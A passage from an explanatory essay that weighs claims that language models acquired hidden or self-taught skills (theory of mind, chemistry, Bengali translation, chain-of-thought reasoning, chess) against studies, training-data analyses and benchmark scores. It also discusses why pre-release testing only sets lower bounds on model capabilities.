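| GPT-3, January 2022 | 70%, age 7 | 70%, age 6 | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2022 | 93%, age 9 | 90%, age 7 | 20%, below age 3 |
| GPT-4 | Not tested | 95% | 75%, age 6 |

The peer-reviewed article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2024) gives the same final scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Between February and March 2023, the January 2022 model's equivalent age fell from seven to six, although its score stayed at 70%. The equivalent ages depend on which children the models are compared with, and Kosinski had switched from a single study of children to a meta-analysis of 178 studies.

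Kosinski wrote in the change log that the models' performance had dropped but that "the results and the conclusions remain the same". That is hard to accept for the models in the talk. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when he rewrote the stories, and then to 20% when he added the controls, so it failed at least one control in two-thirds of the stories where it still recognised the false belief. The revised scores do not support the claim, which Harris and Raskin took from the first preprint, that these models had gained two years of mental age in 11 months. Harris and Raskin could not have known about the revised scores in March 2023, but Ullman's reply was already public, and they did not mention it when presenting the result.

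However, the 20% score may understate GPT-3.5's ability, because the new scoring required a model to complete 16 sentences correctly to get credit for one story, a harder standard than most studies of children use. If its errors were independent, a model that got 90% of the sentences right would solve only 19% of the stories, and one that got 98% right would solve 72%. The large gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could therefore reflect a much smaller difference in how often they got individual sentences right, which would be consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about metrics.

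The revised chart also lists all three GPT-3 versions in the table at about 175 billion parameters, based on an outside estimate. If that is correct, size cannot explain why the later versions did better. Changes in how OpenAI trained the models are a more likely cause, although the talk had presented theory of mind, along with arithmetic and Persian, as something that appears when developers make models bigger.

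### A skill or a familiar pattern

Everyone in this dispute agreed that GPT-3.5 could complete many false-belief stories correctly, but they disagreed about how. It might have worked out what the characters believed, in which case Kosinski had found a real skill after the model's release. Or it might have recognised a familiar kind of story from its training text, in which the character usually turns out to be wrong.

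Kosinski argued that the second explanation would also be remarkable. If a model could solve the stories without theory of mind, by using language patterns that psychologists had never noticed, children might be doing the same, and psychologists would have to reconsider decades of research.

Ullman rejected this dilemma. He thought it was reasonable to trust a test for children and distrust it for language models, because a model has read far more text than any child and probably works differently inside. How words are produced matters, even when the words are the same. It would be rude to ignore a person who wishes you a nice day, but not to ignore a recording of the same words set off by a motion detector.

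For GPT-3.5, the evidence favours Ullman, since its success rate fell so much when the controls were included. GPT-4 is a stronger case for a real skill. It solved 90% of the label stories and 60% of the others with all the controls included. Its answers also changed at sensible points when Kosinski revealed a story one sentence at a time. For example, "chocolate" became certain only after he revealed that Sam had not looked inside the bag.

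The models are also unlikely to have memorised the exact stories. Kosinski reports that a research assistant wrote them in August 2021, that he revised them in 2023, and that the models' training data came from before September 2021. But he accepts that some correct answers probably came from recalling similar stories or from chance and unknown language patterns. According to *Brain in a Vat* (2023), Shapira and colleagues took another intermediate view that year. They thought models had some theory of mind but relied on shallow rules of thumb that failed on slightly different tests.

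If GPT-3.5 was mostly recognising patterns, then the speakers were wrong to say that users had been talking to a model with the hidden social skills of a nine-year-old. But the dispute gives some support to their broader point, because two researchers could see the model's answers, and even the probabilities behind them, and still disagree about whether it had the skill.

### Later tests

Later studies used a wider range of tests. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared several models with people. According to a summary in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, the models and the people both got nearly everything right on false-belief stories, and GPT-4 was better than people at recognising irony.

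GPT-4 had trouble, though, with faux pas, in which somebody says something hurtful without realising it. Llama 2 did at least as well as people on that test, but further analysis suggested that it might simply have tended to answer that the speaker was unaware. That would be much like the shortcuts Kosinski's controls were meant to catch. A model that always answers this way will correctly identify every faux pas, but it will also report one when the speaker meant to be hurtful.

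Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, wrote new questions about chains of mental states, such as "I think that you believe that she knows", and used them to compare five models with adults. Each extra mental state makes the question harder. GPT-4 did about as well as the adults overall and better on chains of six, and Flan-PaLM, a Google model, came close to the adult level.

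These longer chains are less like the familiar Sally and Ann story, so simple recognition is a less convincing explanation. But high scores on harder questions do not show how a model gets its answers. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, praised Kosinski's control stories but asked for tests of more alternatives, including associative learning. They compared the problem to animal research, where scientists have spent decades designing experiments to distinguish an understanding of other minds from simpler ways of producing the same behaviour.

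Much of the recent literature still concerns old models. Street and colleagues published in January 2026, but the two models that did best in their study date from 2022 and 2023. *Understanding Large Language Models*, an overview from July 2026, bases its account of theory of mind on results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This work is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve problems that the GPT-3 of 2020 could not, but it doesn't directly measure how the models of late 2026 would do on altered stories like Ullman's.

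## Chemistry and Bengali, skills said to be self-taught

Straight after theory of mind, Harris gave another example of a skill that people had discovered late. He said that large language models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", and he believed that somebody had discovered this only the week before. About five weeks later, an American television programme made a similar claim about a Google model and Bengali. Both claims suggest that a model had learned a subject its developers never gave it. This is easier to check than a claim about surprise, because it depends on whether the training data contains the subject.

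### The chemistry claim

Harris said that ChatGPT was better at research chemistry than many AI systems trained specifically for it, and that more than 100 million people now had access to this ability. Raskin added that the knowledge was already in the model when OpenAI released it, but people found it only later. They named no study, test or score, which makes this the hardest of their examples to check.

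Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut soon said much the same. On 27 March 2023 (the date Gizmodo gives), he told his million or more Twitter followers that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He wrote that nobody had programmed it to learn the subject, and that it "decided to teach itself, then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked". The podcast edition of the talk had come out three days earlier, but Murphy cited no source in his tweet, so it is unclear whether he got the idea from the talk.

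Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that every sentence of Murphy's description was incorrect, as VentureBeat reported. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, she explained that ChatGPT contains no agent that could decide to teach itself anything, and that its training data included plenty of text about chemistry. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, asked him not to spread misinformation.

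Murphy answered that he had used "taught itself" as shorthand and that his critics were shaming policymakers over terminology. He was partly right. Nobody at OpenAI wrote rules of chemistry into ChatGPT, so one of his sentences is true in its ordinary sense, and Mitchell's objection to "every sentence" went too far. But his shorthand left out that the model was trained on text about chemistry. That training explains why it can answer chemistry questions, though how well it answers them may still be a surprise.

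Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can't Decide to Do Anything* reported that Twitter users added a correction to the tweet, calling ChatGPT "a system of averages". That description is hard to reconcile with GPT-3's arithmetic, since the largest model solved far more sums than it could have memorised.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the White House on AI policy, told VentureBeat that Murphy was sincere but had fallen for an organised campaign of fear-mongering. He mentioned "a show-and-tell in D.C. and San Francisco with deep fakes", which sounds like Harris and Raskin's presentation, although he did not name them. He said he did not know who was behind the campaign, so his claim that it was organised has little support.

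### A study that may lie behind it

The closest match for Harris's claim is research by Kevin Jablonka, Berend Smit and their colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. Shaastra's *The chemistry chatbot* (2024) reports that Jablonka and Smit became curious after reading that GPT-3 had solved a mathematics problem it could not have known. According to the article, they then found that a "refined" GPT-3 rivalled conventional machine learning on chemistry tasks, even with smaller datasets. Harris similarly compared ChatGPT with systems built for chemistry.

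If this was his source, he misreported it. The model was GPT-3, not ChatGPT, and refining a model means training it further, in this case on chemical data. Suppose chemists have measured whether each of 100 dyes dissolves in water. They turn the results into questions and answers, train GPT-3 on them, and then ask it about other dyes. If it does well, its earlier training on ordinary text has somehow prepared it to learn chemistry quickly, an interesting result that few people would have expected. But the chemists would have partly created the skill by training the model on their results, and somebody who asks ChatGPT the same questions is using a model without that training.

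The link to the talk is a guess, however. Harris may have had another study in mind, or a demonstration someone had shown him.

There is also evidence that the released model was bad at chemistry. Clark and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, on introductory problems about acids and bases. It did especially badly on salts, where it solved 10% of the problems, and on titration, where it solved none. It sometimes applied the right rule of thumb and then got the arithmetic wrong. Even after GPT-4 came out, Chemistry World's *Interpreting the impact of AI large language models on chemistry* described language models as struggling to identify simple chemical structures.

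Later models did much better. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reports that language models beat human chemists in every topic area of ChemBench, a set of test questions. In the same tests, the models could not reliably apply chemical reasoning or judge their own performance, so a high score did not amount to an ability to do research.

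OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* reports something closer to what Harris described. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 worked with Molecule.one's Maria system and found an additive that improved a reaction's yield for over 80% of the substances they tried. GPT-5.4 came much later and had access to experiments, so its success does not show that the claim about ChatGPT was true in March 2023.

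The chemistry example is therefore weak support for the critics. Harris did not compare smaller and larger models, so the example does not show an abrupt change, and he cited no failed forecast. The audience had only his word that the ability was discovered late. That may still be true, since chemists kept learning what these models could do by trying them, and OpenAI had experts test GPT-4 before its release partly to find out what it could do.

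### What "60 Minutes" broadcast

The Bengali claim is much better documented. On 16 April 2023 the CBS programme "60 Minutes" showed its correspondent Scott Pelley visiting Google. The CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, contains three consecutive statements that some later reports merged.

In his narration, Pelley said that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills nobody had expected. His example was a Google program that adapted on its own after someone prompted it in "the language of Bangladesh, which it was not trained to know".

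James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that Google had "discovered" that after very little prompting in Bengali, the model "can now translate all of Bengali". He added that Google was trying to reach a thousand languages. He did not say that the training data lacked Bengali.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, then said that people in the field call an aspect of this a "black box", because "you can't quite tell why it said this, or why it got wrong". He added that Google had some ideas about it and was coming to understand it better.

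Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript* labels the first statement as narration and shows that all three statements began within 45 seconds. The audience never heard the question Pichai was answering. His examples are particular answers and mistakes, and he did not mention any language. *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says ‘hallucination problems’ still plague A.I. tech* (Daniel, 2023) connected the same remark with the false statements that chatbots make up. Quartz reported that Manyika had discussed how a system taught itself Bengali "even though it wasn't trained to know the language", but Pelley made that claim, not Manyika.

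The boldest statement came from a journalist, but Google had also made a bold one in 2022. BuzzFeed News identified the program as PaLM, the model behind Google's chatbot Bard, and recalled that Pichai had demonstrated its Bengali at a developers' conference that year. He told the audience that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations.

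### The objections and Google's reply

The day after the broadcast, Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell), a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, wrote that the claim about an untrained language "appears to be a lie". She then set out her evidence in a series of tweets (Mitchell, 2023). Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali among the languages in the model's training data. *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?*, in Analytics India Magazine, confirmed this from the model's datasheet. Mitchell argued that a Bengali prompt simply leads such a model to draw on the Bengali it already has, and that no AI can produce well-formed text in a language it has never had access to.

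Emily Bender, a computational linguistics professor at the University of Washington, criticized Manyika's statement instead, asking what "all of Bengali" could mean and how anyone had tested it. She also objected to Pichai's reply when Pelley asked why Google had released something it did not fully understand. Pichai had said that nobody fully understands the human mind either. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* quotes her as calling his reply a "rhetorical sleight of hand", because human minds are not products that a company chooses to release.

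Bender thought that talk of mysterious emergent properties helps companies avoid responsibility for what they sell and makes good regulation harder. Harris and Raskin had used the same talk to argue for slower releases. Both sides wanted to hold companies to account, but they disagreed about whether saying "nobody understands this" helps or hinders that.

Mitchell had led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru, and AIwire reports that a paper Bender co-wrote led Google to dismiss both Mitchell and Gebru. This history is some reason for caution about what Mitchell and Bender said of Google's motives, but not about what they said of the training data, because their evidence for that was Google's own paper.

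Google's spokesperson, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. PaLM was trained to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but Post said nobody had trained it to translate, to answer questions, or to combine the two. The dispute is therefore partly about the meaning of "trained". Pelley's viewers would have taken it to cover any exposure to Bengali, whereas Post meant specific exercises in translation. Raskin's Persian example has the same ambiguity.

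### How much Bengali was in the data

BuzzFeed News gives Bengali's share of PaLM's training data, from Google's paper, as 0.026%. That sounds like almost nothing, but the data was enormous. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, put the total at 780 billion tokens, so Bengali's share comes to

780,000,000,000 × 0.00026 ≈ 203,000,000 tokens

This would fill about 2,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. A person who had read that many books in Bengali would not be a beginner, but a model needs far more text than a person does to learn a language.

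A separate count supports this figure. Briakou and her colleagues divided PaLM's data into documents or parts of documents, none longer than 2,048 tokens, and found 826,933 in Bengali alone. If these hold about 203 million tokens, they average about 245 tokens each, or a few paragraphs, which is plausible because half of PaLM's data came from social media conversations.

Bengali was still a very small part of the mixture. *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (2024), a survey, says PaLM's data covered 124 languages and about 22% of it was non-English. If the other 123 languages had shared that 22% equally, each would have had about 0.18%, seven times Bengali's share. PaLM's data contained roughly 3,000 English tokens for every Bengali one. *Structural Silence* (2026), a paper about AI and under-represented languages, estimates the ratio in major training collections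 at about 67 to one.

### Translations that nobody put there on purpose

Pichai's 2022 claim was more specific than Pelley's, because a model's training text could contain a great deal of Bengali without pairing any Bengali sentence with its English translation. Briakou and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, tested this idea for 44 languages by searching all of PaLM's training text for such pairs.

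A program first labelled the language of each token. The researchers counted a document as bilingual if it had a run of at least ten English tokens and a run of at least five in the other language. They split the bilingual documents into sentences and used another model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that a sentence and its translation get similar lists. They counted an English sentence and a foreign one as a translation pair if their lists were close enough and the sentences passed further checks on length and language.

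They found more than 30 million pairs. Most involved large European languages, including 6.6 million for French, but 43,046 involved Bengali, spread over 16,138 documents. So PaLM had seen parallel sentences in Bengali and English, contrary to what Pichai told the conference.

The exact number is uncertain. Briakou and colleagues checked a sample of 100 bilingual documents by hand, but only for French, and they expected their tools to be less accurate for languages with little data. The table of counts also contains at least one misprint, since it lists over two trillion English documents, more than the number of tokens in the whole dataset. On the other hand, the method misses translations of single words and phrases. Pichai's "never" could be correct only if all 43,046 pairs were errors.

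These translations could have got there without anyone at Google adding them deliberately, because ordinary text sometimes includes translations. In the French sample, the abstract of a mathematics paper appeared in both languages, and someone on a forum asked how to apologise in French for being disorganised. About a fifth of the sampled documents contained true translations, and another fifth had passages that were related in meaning but weren't translations. Most of the rest only had two languages on the same page, for instance because they cited a French book title.

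To test whether PaLM needed these translations, Briakou and colleagues trained small models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on samples of PaLM's data. In some runs they took out the examples that contained translation pairs, 0.5% of the total, and replaced them with other bilingual text. They then asked the models to translate into English without any solved examples in the prompt, and scored the results with BLEU, a word-matching metric for translations.

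| Languages | Model size | With translations | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, German, Spanish, Italian | 1 billion | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| French, German, Spanish, Italian | 8 billion | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 29 languages with little data, including Bengali | 1 billion | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 29 languages with little data, including Bengali | 8 billion | 2.6 | 2.0 |

For the four European languages, the smaller model's score fell by more than half and the larger one's by about 8%. PaLM had 68 times as many parameters as the larger test model. If the trend continued, PaLM might have translated nearly as well without training on any translations. The scores for languages such as Bengali are too low to show much, since both test models could barely translate them.

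This partly supports Google's position. Post's claim that PaLM learned to translate without being taught is wrong if it means that the training data contained no translations, but it may be right that PaLM did not depend on them. Nobody has trained a model of PaLM's size on the same data with the translations removed, so the question is still open.

Another run by Briakou and colleagues also gives some support to Mitchell's stronger claim, that a model cannot speak a language it has never had access to. They removed nearly all text that was not in English. The 8-billion-parameter model could still translate from some European languages, with a score of 17.3, but only from those written in the Latin alphabet. It may have relied on their resemblance to English or on foreign text that the filter had missed. Bengali has its own script, so a model trained only on English would have had little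 resemblance to use.

### Whether anyone could have forecast the skill

The training data shows that Pelley was wrong to say PaLM was not trained to know Bengali, and that Pichai was wrong to say it had never seen parallel sentences. It does not show that anyone forecast how well PaLM would do. Manyika's words "we discovered" suggest that nobody at Google had, and neither Post nor Pichai mentioned a forecast.

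Briakou and colleagues measured how well PaLM translated Bengali. Their results partly answer Bender's question about testing, but they came after the broadcast. They used 1,012 sentences from the English Wikipedia and scored the translations with chrF, which gives partial credit for matching runs of characters. When the prompt named the languages in English and contained no solved examples, PaLM scored 27.8 and wrote in the right language only about two-thirds of the time. With five solved examples, it scored 47.2 and always wrote in Bengali. Manyika was therefore right that a little prompting makes a big difference. But a test on about a thousand encyclopedia sentences cannot show that a model can translate "all of Bengali", and PaLM's Bengali scores were well below its 70.7 for French.

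Bengali was not a special case either. The table compares it with other languages, using the researchers' counts and PaLM's scores for translating from English when given five examples.

| Language | Documents in that language | Translation pairs with English | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 110.0 million | 6,618,381 | 70.7 |
| Persian | 8.1 million | 79,731 | 51.4 |
| Pashto | 2.5 million | 12,841 | 33.6 |
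| Hindi | 1.4 million | 121,092 | 51.6 |
| Kyrgyz | 0.9 million | 37,484 | 43.2 |
| Bengali | 0.8 million | 43,046 | 47.2 |
| Georgian | 0.8 million | 34,939 | 48.1 |
| Tamil | 0.7 million | 41,466 | 51.2 |

Scores in different languages are only roughly comparable, because chrF is calculated from characters and scripts differ. Still, someone who had tested PaLM on Kyrgyz, Georgian and Tamil, which had similar amounts of data to Bengali, could have estimated its Bengali score fairly well in advance. The amount of text is an imperfect guide, though, since Pashto had three times as many documents as Bengali and scored nearly 14 points lower.

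Forecasting the score before training PaLM would have been much harder. On the same test, the small models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, averaged 6.3 and 8.8 for the 29 languages with little data. If each doubling in size had continued to add the same number of points, a model of PaLM's size would have scored about 14, but PaLM averaged 47.4.

That comparison is unfair to a forecaster. The small models had processed about 105 billion tokens, less than a seventh of what PaLM had, and Briakou and colleagues trained them to study the effect of translations, not to predict anything. A proper series of models might have forecast the result much better. But chrF gives partial credit, so the gap is not simply the result of a metric that accepts only perfect answers. This suggests that a developer who knew exactly how much Bengali was in the data could still have been badly wrong about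 how well PaLM would translate it.

According to *Structural Silence*, a 2025 evaluation of ten more recent models found lower scores in Bengali than in English across model families. The gap was larger for smaller models and also varied with how efficiently a model split Bengali words into tokens. So having a language in the training data is necessary, or nearly so, for a model to learn it, but developers can't predict from that alone how good the model will be at it.

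### The diagnosis of unexamined data

Margaret Mitchell thought Google's executives sounded so surprised because the company was choosing not to know what it had trained its model on. Harris and Raskin had instead blamed missing technology. AIwire reports her suspicion that Google "literally does not understand how it works" and has an incentive not to. In this view, Google really didn't understand its model, but could have learned much of what it was missing by examining its own data.

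The study of PaLM's data is the best evidence for her view. Pichai told an audience in 2022 that PaLM had never seen parallel sentences. Three researchers later showed that it had, using a language tagger, a sentence-matching model and access to the files, without any breakthrough in interpretability. They also found that the number of documents in a language correlates strongly (0.94) with the number of translations, so even a count of Bengali documents should have made Pichai's advisers doubt the claim. OpenAI's discovery of BIG-Bench material in GPT-4's training data is a similar case.

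Mitchell's charge that Google chose not to know what was in its data is harder to support. Google had measured Bengali's share of the data and published it, which is how she knew about it. Two of the three people who later counted the translations were Google employees. It seems at least as likely that the executives who spoke in public had not asked colleagues who knew what was in the data or could have found out.

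Examining the data would not have removed all the surprise. Google would have learned that PaLM had seen 203 million tokens of Bengali and tens of thousands of translated sentences, and so could probably translate to some extent, but not that it would score 47 instead of 14. Mitchell's diagnosis explains why people thought the skill had come from nowhere, but not how a model turns so little Bengali into a usable skill.

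Mitchell made the point again in *Oversight of AI*, written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 (Mitchell, 2024). The gaps it listed in the industry's approach included the measurement of data and the relationship between what goes into a model and what comes out. In a response to the open letter of March 2023, Bender and her co-authors had already called for rules requiring companies to document and disclose their training data.

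The chemistry claim shows why disclosure of training data matters for such arguments. Melanie Mitchell could say confidently that ChatGPT's training data included a lot of chemistry, because any large collection of web pages and books would. But she could not say how much, or whether it contained worked answers to the sort of question that had impressed Harris. For Bengali, anyone could quickly check Pelley's claim because Google had published a list of languages, but only people with access to the data could check Pichai's.

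## Skills found by changing the prompt

PaLM's training data explained its ability in Bengali. Users discovered some other skills in models that had already finished training, just by finding a better prompt. These discoveries are the easiest to verify because the same model fails with one prompt and succeeds with another. The best-documented example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer.

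### Writing out the steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) illustrated the method by asking how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.

The ordinary few-shot prompt began with a solved problem in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three, with the answer given as 11. Asked next how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more, the model wrongly answered 27. Wei and colleagues then expanded the example to explain that two cans of three make 6 balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11. This time the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

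This probably works because a model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. To give the answer straight away, it has to do both sums at once. If it writes "23 − 20 = 3" first, the 3 becomes part of its input, and only 3 + 6 remains.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra computation alone explained the improvement by having LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer instead of steps. On GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems, LaMDA scored 6.4% with the dots and 6.5% with an ordinary prompt. It scored 6.1% when it explained its answer after giving it, and 14.3% when it wrote out the steps first.

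The gains were larger for other models. Each prompt contained eight solved problems, which the researchers had written themselves.

| Model | GSM8K, answers only | GSM8K, with steps |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 137 billion parameters | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| code-davinci-002, OpenAI's programming model | 19.7% | 63.1% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9% | 56.9% |

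A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the solved problems. They put "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write, then fed everything back to it with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" added at the end. The accuracy of text-davinci-002 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of 600 word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

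This is better evidence of a hidden skill than the result with solved problems. The added sentence contains no mathematics and no method to copy, so the model already had whatever it used to solve the problems.

The exact wording greatly affected the score. On MultiArith, "Let's think" scored 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%. The method also lowered the score on a test of common sense, from 68.8% to 64.6%. In some of the model's mistakes there, its reasoning led it to name several options instead of one.

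### Why small models did not benefit

Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 models of 2020 on MultiArith, with eight solved problems in the prompt.

| Parameters | Answers only | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| 175 billion | 8.1% | 44.3% |

With ordinary prompts, the largest model was hardly better than the smallest. With steps, it was about ten times as good.

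Part of the reason is that one mistake can ruin the result, as Barak pointed out about long tasks. Small models can even do worse when they write more. On single-step problems, the accuracy of a GPT-3 version that Wei and colleagues believed to have 6.7 billion parameters fell from 13.5% to 3.9%.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reported that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, were weak at arithmetic, and often repeated themselves without reaching an answer. It also examined 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and attributed 20 to misunderstanding the problem and 18 to a missing step. When asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, that model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The 540-billion-parameter version converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8.

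Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Their results suggest a lower threshold, at least for PaLM, since the prompting raised its 62-billion-parameter version's score on GSM8K from 9.6% to 29.9%. But they were right that nobody could have predicted the benefit by extrapolating from small models, and the 2022 survey of emergent abilities listed the method for that reason.

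Developers prefer to experiment on small models because they are cheap. But a developer who tried step-by-step prompts on a model with a billion parameters would have concluded that the prompts were useless.

### How late the discovery was

Andy Matuschak's *Chain-of-thought reasoning* describes the method as a case study in AI risk. Wei and colleagues published their paper 19 months after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, so in Matuschak's view it took people that long to discover that a public model was much more capable than they had thought. He took this as a sign that reliable testing before release may be impossible.

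His argument is weaker than the scores suggest, because the models that scored well were either new or private. OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* presents text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 as new versions, and a forum post, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, dates their release to 15 March 2022. Wei and colleagues had first posted their paper two months earlier, so they must have added the results for these models in a revision. Their other high scores came from LaMDA and PaLM, which Google had kept private. Kojima and colleagues tested OpenAI's models in April and May 2022, when text-davinci-002 was at most two and a half months old. Its rise from 17.7% to 78.7% is therefore not evidence that a skill had gone unnoticed since 2020.

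The fair comparison is with the original GPT-3. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised its MultiArith score from 3.3% to only 19.0%, but adding worked examples raised it from 8.1% to 44.3%. So Matuschak was right that the 2020 model could do far more than its ordinary scores showed, though the improvement was smaller than in the famous figures.

According to the writer Gwern, players of AI Dungeon and early users of OpenAI's service discovered step-by-step prompting in July 2020, within about two months of the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3 failed at most multiplication when asked directly, but it could often succeed if users set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. Enthusiasts discussed the technique widely, and several academic groups later rediscovered it.

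The skill was still a late discovery, because hobbyists found it after OpenAI had tested and described the model. They found it within weeks, but researchers took most of the next two years to measure it.

### A model that could play chess

On 18 September 2023, Slatton (2023) reported on Twitter that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a new OpenAI model, could play chess at a rating of about 1800. He had earlier announced that GPT models could not play chess. He had expected GPT-4 to reach about 1000, but it had lost badly to a chess program that looked only one move ahead, even when he described the board in detail and used chain-of-thought prompting.

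These figures are Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a draw counts as half a point. A player rated 1800 should score about 64% against one rated 1700 and 24% against one rated 2000. Slatton said the model easily beat the chess program Stockfish at a level he rated 1700 and lost respectably at a level he rated 2000. Those results fit his estimate, which is rough.

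Other people soon confirmed that the model could play. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, a casual player, connected it to the chess site Lichess, where anyone could challenge it. It beat him but lost to one of his colleagues. Prompted by Slatton's post, Mathieu Acher tested the model more systematically against chess engines in *Debunking the Chessboard*. He found a similar rating, but the model still attempted illegal moves in some games.

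Slatton thought the difference between the two models came from how OpenAI had finished training them. The GPT-4 he had tested was a chat model. OpenAI had trained it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the training favours the kind of answer they prefer. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct instead continued a text, so a tester could give it the written record of a game and it would add the next move.

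This explanation is incomplete. *Rauno's Shortform* reports that the blogger dynomight found no comparable gap between other companies' chat models and their plainer versions. It also reports that GPT-4 lost many of its games against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by proposing illegal moves. GPT-4 may have lost track of the board rather than known nothing about chess.

Training data probably matters too. The software developer Simon Willison quoted an OpenAI paper in a blog post (Willison, 2024). According to the paper, GPT-4's training data included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. Willison thought this explained why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess by then. The 1800 figure may not explain Slatton's estimate, because the paper concerns GPT-4 and OpenAI may have trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on different games.

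The data cannot be the whole explanation either, since GPT-4 had those games and still played badly for Slatton. Prompts seem to account for some of the difference. Willison reported that dynomight got a huge improvement by including three examples of valid moves in the prompt. Making the model repeat the whole game so far before choosing its next move also helped.

Slatton reported the result while the model was new, so chess is a better example of a skill wrongly judged absent than of one that stayed hidden long after release. A competent tester tried several kinds of prompt on GPT-4, including the one that had worked well for arithmetic, and drew a conclusion about GPT models in general that results from another OpenAI model soon disproved.

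### What a failed test shows

A tester can try only some of the possible prompts. If s(p) is a model's score with prompt p, then

best score among the prompts tried ≤ best score among all possible prompts

A tester's measurement is a lower bound on the most that users might later achieve with a model. Wei and colleagues made the same point when they wrote that standard prompting gives "only" a lower bound on what models can do.

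*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that two researchers tried their best to write a chain-of-thought prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, and failed. A third then wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Without the third researcher, the group would have had good reason to think the model incapable of the task. In the discussion of *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, an early forum post on the technique, someone experimenting with GPT-3 wrote that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and that they "almost quit several times".

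Trivial details of a prompt can also spoil a test. Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 a set of yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would score about 50%. The model scored 12.7% when the prompt ended "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3% when they removed the words in brackets. A score as far below guessing as 12.7% suggests that the model often gave no usable answer.

A failed test is evidence that a model lacks a skill, and a more thorough test gives stronger evidence. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have a skill or lack it. If a quick test would reveal the skill only 20% of the time, a failure still leaves a 44% chance that the model has it. If a thorough search would reveal it 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 9%. But nobody knows these detection rates for a new model, because they depend on prompts that nobody has invented yet.

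By late 2023, researchers had a rough estimate of how much such inventions could add. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed five kinds of improvement to a finished model: better prompts, tools such as a web browser, programs that organise the model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating data for further training. They expressed each benefit as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement.

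With step-by-step prompting, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored 29.9% on GSM8K, while the largest version scored 17.9% without it. The largest version had used about nine times as much compute, so on this test step-by-step prompting raised the score more than a ninefold increase in compute did. On SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, it slightly lowered the smaller model's score, from 48.2% to 46.7%.

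Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The estimates come from published results, and researchers are more likely to publish a technique that works, so a typical attempt to improve a model probably gains less.

They also found that further training usually costs less than 1% of the original training, so many people other than the developer can afford to improve a model if they have the necessary access. A company that tests only the bare model before release may find that its users soon have the equivalent of a much larger one.

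### What OpenAI tested before it released GPT-4

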